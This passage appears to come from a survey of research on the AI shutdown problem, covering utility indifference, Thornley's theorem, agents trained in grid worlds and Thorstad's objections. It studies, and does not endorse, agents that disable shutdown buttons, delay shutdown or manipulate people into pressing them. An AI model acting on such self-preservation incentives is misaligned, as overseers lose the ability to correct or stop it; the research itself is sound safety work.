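The size of the correction depends on when the agent calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that sets the correction equal to the reward the agent could still expect once it has reached the button. If that reward is 8, and a detour around the button leads to a reward of 9, the agent takes the detour. The agent has no reason to take the detour if the correction instead equals the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

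*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference works. One is that the best plan when nobody asks for shutdown must already keep the human watchful and able to shut down the agent and anything it has built, which assumes much of what the designers wanted the method to provide. Another is that the agent must give every possible instruction a nonzero probability. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a more elaborate design meets six such requirements, including obedient successors, because the agent has an incentive to protect the reward function that contains the shutdown rule. That result also depends on several conditions, including some about how engineers physically build the agent.

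A different response is to accept an agent that wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend this approach in *Shutdown seeking AI* and argue that it can overcome the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button.

Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem, in which an agent can leave a button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy some standard conditions and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Such an agent reliably works to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and works to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

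Thornley therefore proposes agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life and compare only lives of the same length. In the example with the button, a long life is worth 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. The agent ignores that disabling the button makes a long life more likely, so it has no reason to disable it.

In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where agents can collect coins and press a button that delays shutdown. They rewarded the agents for making each possible length of life equally likely and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

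Thorstad objects to how much the agent gives up. If the best short life collects 1 coin and the best long life collects 1,000, the trained agent chooses each half the time and averages about 500 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000. The trained agent still gets full marks for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Some loss seems unavoidable, since an agent that would delay shutdown for 999 more coins has a reason to resist it. The agents also still delay shutdown half the time when doing so loses them nothing. The proposal is meant to produce agents that won't sacrifice reward to avoid shutdown, which is a weaker property than never avoiding it.

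Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent expects 10 from continuing, but after an urgent request it thinks there is a 20% chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent prefers to shut down. It may also care about respecting the request itself. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

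This reply works only if the agent trusts the request and cares about the disaster, and Thorstad agrees that anyone who doubts this needs to argue the point. It also requires people to make the request before the agent can touch the button, as they do in Thorstad's model. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts first, and if it has already disabled the button, the request that would have changed its mind may never arrive. An agent that cares about the disaster has a reason to keep the button working so that it can receive the warning, unlike an agent that cares only about its work.
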